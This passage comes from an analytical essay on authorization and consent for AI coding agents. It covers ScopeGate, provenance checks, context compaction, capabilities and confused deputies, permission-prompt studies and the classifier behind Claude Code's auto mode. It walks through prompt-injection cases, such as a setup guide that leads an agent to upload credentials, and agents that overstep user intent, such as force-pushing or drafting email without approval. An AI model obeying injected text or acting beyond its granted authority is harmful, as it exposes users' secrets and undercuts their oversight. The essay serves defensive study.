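A check like this could stop the upload of the programmer's keys. It would not stop her agent from adding a back door to the repaired code or running a command that deletes her photographs, since neither sends her data anywhere. The check would also have to run in a network proxy, because programs that her agent starts from the shell open their own connections.

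### The right tool and the wrong account

Per-call authorization means checking each proposed tool call and its concrete values outside the model. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three agent toolkits for this check: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the agent may use a tool with the particular values the model supplied.

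Mellafe Zuvic calls choosing the tools "capability gating", which is unrelated to Hardy's capabilities. If a shop gives its agent a refund tool, that establishes that the agent may issue refunds, but not that it may refund a particular amount to a particular account. Checking the format of the account number doesn't help, because the attacker's account number is also well formed. Stripe's toolkit can limit the agent to certain actions and use a restricted key, but within those limits it passes on the model's choice of amount, customer and redirect address. Developers can add their own checks, and Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine what Stripe's servers do with a request.

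Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar result for LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They found partial protection in MCP, whose rules tie each access token to one server. Both work for a company that sells an authorization layer for agents, but anyone can check the public code they describe.

Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, is ordinary code between the model and the tools. For each proposed call, it does the following:

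1. It refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list.
2. It compares each restricted argument with a list of permitted values.
3. For a payment, it requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. For tools that need it, it requires an idempotency key, a code that keeps a repeated request from taking effect twice. The key must come from the trusted software and not from the model.
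5. It allows the call if it has passed every check, and refuses it if anything goes wrong along the way.

The policy must come from the people who run the system. If a model wrote the list of permitted accounts, an injection that changed the proposed account could also change the list.

In one demonstration, the model outputs a tool call that would change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code executes the call in a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate refuses it. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, some of which used invisible characters or look-alike letters. An earlier version had accepted one of these attempts, which gave the amount as a special value meaning "not a number", because that value doesn't count as greater than the ceiling. In another test, a model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for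 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized proposals. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These results are less surprising than they look, because the list of permitted payout accounts has one entry. Every other account fails the comparison, even if the attacker has persuaded the model to use it. The tests mainly show that the comparison has no obvious bugs. The method is still attractive, because a short list of valid values makes the model's judgment irrelevant.

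A shell command has no such list, because the shell tool's only argument is a program. Zhou and colleagues mention a Claude Code bug from March 2026 that checked only the first part of a compound command against the list of forbidden commands. The programmer could replace the shell with narrower tools, such as one that deploys a named project to a named server. ScopeGate could then check both names, but she would need a separate tool for every job.

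When nobody can list the valid values, a system can sometimes check where a value came from instead. Zhou and colleagues built a citation agent that can add an entry to a bibliography only if it fetched the entry from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent can write code to sort and filter entries, but it can't write an entry itself. None of its 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an agent with an ordinary search tool. This works because everyone involved trusts DBLP for citations, but the programmer has no equally trustworthy source of shell commands.

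### Which words are the user's

ScopeGate's operator knows the merchant's account in advance, but the user of a personal agent wants something different each time. Progent, a research system, therefore has a model write a new policy from the user's request before any tool runs. If the user asks the agent to pay her landlord at a certain account, the policy should permit payment only to that account. This requires the software to identify which text came from the user.

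Long sessions make it difficult to authorize each action by where the request came from. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied what happens when a harness condenses a long conversation to save space. A model summarizes the earlier turns, and in all 1,108 automatic cases they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a message from the user. If the summary repeats a stranger's text, that text then appears to come from the user.

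In one experiment, a user gives the agent her landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number but doesn't include any instruction to pay it. After the harness summarizes the conversation, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies that GPT-4o wrote from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, and policies from the newer GPT-5.5 allowed it in 59%. Policies written from the user's own messages never allowed it. The models that wrote the summaries were good at flagging planted instructions, but a wrong account number doesn't look like an attack.

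Keeping the policy from the first request would avoid the problem, but with that policy the agent completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues propose a better fix, in which software authenticates each user message on arrival, stores it word for word, and gives only these messages to the model that writes the policy. The agent still reads the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 test sessions. CaMeL, which relies on the labels of values, let through 3 of 36 attacks after the harness had condensed the conversation.

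Even perfect records of authorship have a limit, because this design treats text that the user pastes into her own message as hers. It would have treated the emailed prompt in Anthropic's exercise the same way.

### What capabilities leave open

Hardy's remedy was to combine the name of a resource with permission to use it. ELBA does this for files. An agent's program can open a file only through a reference derived from a folder it has received, and writing out the path of a password file instead produces an error before the program runs. ELBA also follows symbolic links and refuses those that lead out of the folder, so Wiz's linked settings file would not have worked.

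Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that capabilities alone don't stop every attack of this kind. They used a small programming language in which each memory cell has an owner. A program is safe, by their definition, if for each cell the attacker wants to change, at least one of these statements holds:

- The attacker can't affect the cell's final value.
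- The attacker could have written that value directly, without the deputy's help.

Tymshare's compiler fails both tests, and capabilities fix it, as Hardy argued. But they don't fix a deputy that copies a value from a cell the attacker can write into a cell the attacker can't write. The deputy rightly holds the capability for the protected cell and hasn't been tricked into using the wrong one. The attacker supplies the number 42, and the deputy writes it. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection through a web server. In another example, the deputy writes 41 or 42 depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker controls, so the attacker affects the result without supplying either number.

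Capabilities do stop every attack if deputies never hold references to the cells an attacker wants, but Rajani and colleagues say this restriction makes the language "useless for almost all practical purposes". They instead label each value with the parties that influenced it, including by affecting which steps the program runs, and check the labels before each write. They prove that this stops all the attacks in their language. It also stops some harmless programs, much as the policy checks in CaMeL and ELBA did.

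This result doesn't refute Miller and colleagues. They claimed only that capabilities give "much better support" for avoiding confused deputies, and their strongest statement concerned an attacker who names a resource. Some capability researchers would not call the copying program a confused deputy. Alan Karp, replying to Miller (2026) in the mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, defines one as a program that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". In the copying example, the program's own code designates the cell. Karp also says that least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with confused deputies, and that he often sees people working on the safety of AI agents mistakenly connect the two.

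The programmer's agent is vulnerable to both kinds of attack. If it had a capability only for the project folder, it could not reach her credentials even if it followed the passage in the setup guide. But she has to let it write to her code, and everything it writes there depends on code and documents by strangers. A passage that gets the agent to weaken a password check is an attack of the copying kind.

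### "Follow the instructions in this file"

Suppose the programmer tells her agent to follow the setup guide. Her request is genuine, but it lets the guide's author influence what the agent does next. CaMeL's planning model can't write the steps in advance, because they are in the file. The agent can't do what she asked if the policy treats the guide as untrusted, but if she marks it as trusted, the stranger's passage becomes part of the plan.

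Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies here. Let *p*_L be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate document, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's document. For any system that sees only text, with nothing outside the text to show who wrote it,

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. An attacker who copies the format of real notices and picks a plausible account number brings TV close to 0. The system will then accept forged notices about as often as real ones, however good its model is.

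The solution is to authenticate the document's source, for example with a digital signature. This would work well for the landlord's notice but less well for the setup guide, because the project's signature would also cover a malicious passage that its maintainers had accepted by mistake.

Rajani and colleagues let a programmer mark part of a program as endorsed, meaning that it deliberately acts on another party's behalf. Their definition of safety then no longer applies to that part. In their version of the Tymshare story, the endorsed part calculates a bill from the user's source code. The user can change the bill by submitting a longer program, but he can't write whatever he likes in the billing file, because a fixed calculation determines what goes there. When an agent is told to follow a guide, a model that can run shell commands takes the place of that fixed calculation.

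The programmer could delegate less. She could reasonably let a setup guide choose which packages to install and which settings to create in the project folder, but not where her keys go. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that applies this principle to sub-agents, so that whoever passes on authority can narrow it but never widen it. In their simulation, a hijacked sub-agent could take an average of 1.5 actions out of 8,100, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited the full credentials. However, the simulation took the limits of each task as given. Someone would have to work out what "set up the project" includes, and a guide allowed to choose packages could still choose a malicious one.

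Prudentia, an extension of FIDES, leaves some of these decisions to the user. When the labels would block an action, she can endorse the data or approve that one action. Zhou and colleagues cite Prudentia's designers for the idea that label checks can safely reduce the number of approvals, because the agent doesn't need to ask about an action that complies with the policy. But nearly every useful step in a setup guide comes from a stranger, so the programmer would have to endorse or approve commands that she had asked the agent to read for her.

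## Do consent prompts protect the user?

A permission prompt stops the agent before an action and asks the user to approve it, to return the decision to the person whose authority the action would use. Labels can record that a command came from a stranger's setup guide, but not whether the programmer wants it to run. The harness asks her because she knows or can work out the answer.

A consent prompt has to go to the person with the authority to decide. If Tymshare's compiler had asked its user whether to overwrite BILL, he would have said yes, and his consent would have been worthless because the records belonged to the company. In the failing test, the credentials belong to the programmer, so a prompt before the upload would reach the one person entitled to refuse it.

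Her approval is meaningful only under certain conditions:

1. The prompt shows her the action that will really run.
2. She understands what the action will do.
3. She is paying attention when she decides.
4. Her approval covers that action and no other.

Attacks on coding agents have already exploited flaws in how the agents obtain and keep the user's consent. Some assistants showed the name of a link instead of the file it pointed to, and Codex kept treating a project's configuration as trusted after its contents had changed. Even if a prompt is accurate, the user may not read or understand it.

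### A command on one line

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the user the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). In one of its examples, the prompt shows the exact command, `python3 setup.py`, but a user who approves it authorizes whatever the script contains.

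Sometimes the whole command looks harmless and the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all unobjectionable, so the user has to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

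They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six harmless requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
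| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information seems to help a good deal, but the benefit of the added sentence is less certain. The best estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Even with the best prompt, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half of all requests were unsafe. A programmer whose last thousand prompts were all fine has much less reason to look closely. She also has less time, since 200 prompts at 33 seconds each would take her nearly two hours.

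### Ninety-seven percent

Software makers had this problem long before agents. Android phones used to list an app's permissions before installing it. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and others as finding that few users paid attention to these screens or understood them. They also cite a 2010 field experiment on consent dialogs by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, in which people tended to accept whatever looked like familiar boilerplate.

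Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them. The comparison with plans has a similar problem, because people reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another way to write the code.

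Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and about 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of the users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover anything run by the Python or Node interpreter, which permits practically everything.

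This looks like approval fatigue, which also makes past approvals a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, and that a tool shouldn't assume from it that the user wants the same decision made for her in future.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

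Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, the language model that decides in the user's place.

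The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were ones that only the classifier blocked and six were ones that only a tester blocked. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

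Together, the classifier and human review would have blocked 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands. That is six more than the classifier alone, a gain of just over half a percentage point.

Testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked, so whatever made a command hard for the classifier to catch seems to have made it hard for people too.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests fatigue, but fatigue within a session can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because about five in six of those who saw one early approved it too. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work.

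There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to the programmer and her keys. Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial project with none of their own code or secrets in it, and someone with nothing to lose may reasonably click through a prompt to finish the job. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. But the task was probably easier than real life, partly because the command was clearly dangerous, whereas the stranger in the setup guide would try to make his look routine.

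Still, the testers would have had to be six and a half times as vigilant to match the classifier. Higher stakes would surely make people more vigilant, but probably not by that much.

People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those asked to approve or reject each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excess ones. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain words, such as adding $12 travel insurance. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much either feature contributed.

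Even so, 30 of those 34 people approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had requested, while only seven approved a public post saying that the user was traveling. They seem to have judged actions more by whether they were helpful or harmful than by whether they were part of the task. A stranger can exploit this by describing an upload as a step in setup.

### What auto mode's classifier sees

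Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the system in March 2026 as a research preview, for people who would otherwise switch prompts off altogether. A proposed action goes through the following steps, which Anthropic describes in its engineering account:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without review. So do commands covered by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as one that allows all Python.
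2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, on the grounds that the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it objects, a second pass reasons about the action at length and decides.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to look for a way around the block.
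5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. In an automated run with nobody to ask, it stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because an agent that has gone wrong might argue convincingly for a bad action, and it withholds tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. In the failing-test example, the classifier would receive a request to repair a test, followed by a command that sends a credentials file to an unfamiliar address. It would not receive the stranger's passage, so the passage couldn't directly influence its decision.

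The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier everything, but it then did worse at detecting overeager actions. With only tool calls as input, it missed the fewest but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

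### How often the classifier is wrong

In an early test by Anthropic, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangerous actions by adding the second pass, because the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and brought back much of the interruption that auto mode is meant to remove.

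In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) is asking to tidy a proposed change, but hasn't mentioned force-pushing, which can overwrite history on the server. People who click "don't ask again" create the same problem, because their approval also covers more than they had in mind.

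*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this weakness with 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Code's auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorization, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. They suggest that a fairly vague request, such as "fix the failing test", gives the classifier little information about what the user has authorized.

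Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Anthropic reports that when Apollo tested again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The combined figure slightly overstates the improvement, because Anthropic had worked from some of those attacks. On the unseen set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

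Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on three of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October the company announced that, from the next week, most of its other Claude apps would also default to auto mode on the same kinds of plan. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while automated runs still started in manual mode.

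### One fallible model judging another

An obvious objection is that auto mode uses one unreliable language model to guard another. Willison wrote in March that he trusted a sandbox with fixed rules far more than protection based on prompts. In August he described an attack that he didn't see how any version of auto mode could stop. A package's documentation tells the agent to download model files with a second package before running the tests. The command looks just like ordinary setup, but the second package steals data.

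Because everybody has the same classifier, attackers can also test attacks on it on their own machines. Johann Rehberger's claimed attack on auto mode shows what such testing might achieve.

The usual reply is that auto mode should be compared with the review people actually perform, and on that comparison Anthropic has the stronger argument. Its experiment found a very large gap in auto mode's favor. Among real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The session data is weaker evidence than the experiment, since users chose their own mode, possibly for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. Trajectory Labs' test adds little to this comparison, because the models hardly needed auto mode.

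But "people" here means typical people. Anthropic concedes that switching is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually. For the quarter of sessions that begin with no prompts, almost any competent check is an improvement. A programmer with access to her employer's production servers should keep reviewing the commands that touch them, if she actually reads them.

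Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click OK every few steps. But he notes that it let through 11% of dangerous commands in the experiment, wants independent confirmation, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. The experiment is good evidence about who should answer a prompt, but his preference is sound because a wrong answer does much less harm if the agent can't reach the credentials, whoever gives it.

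The user may also not know that a model is answering the consent prompt for her. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems and tried five commercial agents. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but with it on, Claude created an email draft without asking. Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it. Codex, by contrast, had an explicit switch for automatic review, which was off by default. A user who chose "Needs approval" had asked to make the decision herself, unlike one who turns on auto mode, who has at least agreed to let a model decide.

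### Asking less often, and about more

If attention is scarce, one solution is to ask users to make fewer decisions. Sandboxing does that, and cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Another is to let users settle questions in advance, but people are reluctant to do so. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask".

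These participants saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those who approved everything individually, but they blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead, they had personally approved 133. Perhaps having written rules made them feel that somebody had already checked. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized, but it doesn't support the idea that people automatically answer prompts better when they see fewer of them.

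Asking users to approve plans is more promising. A plan arrives once, usually before the work begins, and concerns something the user has an opinion on. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do read plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), on how developers work with coding agents, also proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting.

Suppose the programmer approves a plan to run the test, find the fault and repair it. The agent then reads the setup guide and proposes an upload, which isn't in the plan. The plan protects her only if software outside the model enforces it, as CaMeL's interpreter does. Otherwise the plan is only text in the prompt. Debugging also often requires changing the plan, and a plan broad enough to avoid this ("install whatever the project needs") may also allow the stranger's command.

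Designers can also reduce the number of decisions that need to be right the first time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes checkpoints that a developer can return to, for code changes and other actions. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a harness that can roll back a command if the approver blocks it. In such a system the programmer could see which files a script had changed, which is much easier than predicting the changes from `python3 setup.py`.

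Rollback can't recall a secret that has left the machine, so it makes sense to let reversible work proceed and save prompts for actions such as sending data, spending money and deleting things on a server. Hossain and colleagues suggest narrowing the prompts further, to cases where their monitor lacks the evidence to decide, and telling the user what is missing. The monitor tracks what each file came from. In 120 hostile runs, it reduced one agent's unsafe effects from 52 to 6 by blocking alone, without asking anyone.

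### An approval that fits one object

When a prompt is necessary, the approval should cover only what the prompt asked about. An early version of Commey's broker failed to enforce this, even though its prompt was accurate. An agent asked to read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless test certificate. The broker followed the link and showed the reviewer the real file, and the reviewer approved the request. The agent then ran a script that pointed the link at `.env`, the file with the project's secrets, and presented the approval. The broker accepted it because the request still named `cert.txt`.

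Commey fixed this by tying each single-use approval to the file itself. When he removed only that tie, two more of his attacks succeeded.

This solves the problem of what the approval covers, and following links before asking solves the problem of what the prompt shows. Neither ensures that the reviewer understands the request or thinks about it. Commey acknowledges that the agent's stated reason, which appears in the prompt, could persuade a reviewer, and that his system can't judge whether a commit is harmful. He didn't study reviewers' accuracy or fatigue.

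Narrow approvals also mean more prompts. Copilot CLI and Codex both let users approve something once, or for the session or longer, and users who have answered many prompts will be strongly tempted to choose the longer approval. Single-use approvals are practical only for a short list of sensitive objects, with a sandbox or a classifier handling the rest.

### Choosing a file instead of approving one

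Some of the most successful consent in computing goes unnoticed because users give it in the course of a task. A web page can't normally read the files on a visitor's computer. If she wants to upload a photograph, the browser opens a file picker, and the page receives only the file she selects. The browser controls the picker, so the page can't make the selection for her. Choosing the photograph gives the page permission to read it, so the browser doesn't ask separately.

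This kind of file picker is a user interface for Hardy's capability. The user names the file and grants access to it in one act, so there is no separate permission to misapply. The picker would have protected Tymshare's billing records if it had offered the compiler's user only files that he could write to. It also avoids much of the attention problem, because the user is doing something she set out to do. If a picker opens unexpectedly, she can't approve the request by reflex, because she would have to find a file to give it.

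In the failing-test example, a stranger who wanted the credentials would need the agent to persuade the programmer to open her home directory and select them. A convincing lie about setup might persuade her, but she would have to do more than click once.

A user can't pick every file an agent needs. Repairing one test may mean reading 50 of them, and an agent is useful partly because it finds the right ones itself. She can pick the project folder instead, which is roughly how Claude Cowork handles access, but that choice is much coarser and may last longer than she expects. Michael and Roesner found no way within Cowork to withdraw access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without access, but old ones kept it when the user returned to them.

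Picking also works best when there is a set of options. For a deployment, the harness could show the programmer her own servers and let her choose one, and the agent would receive permission to deploy only there. A shell command can't be picked from a list in this way because the agent has to write it, so the programmer still has to read it before approving it.
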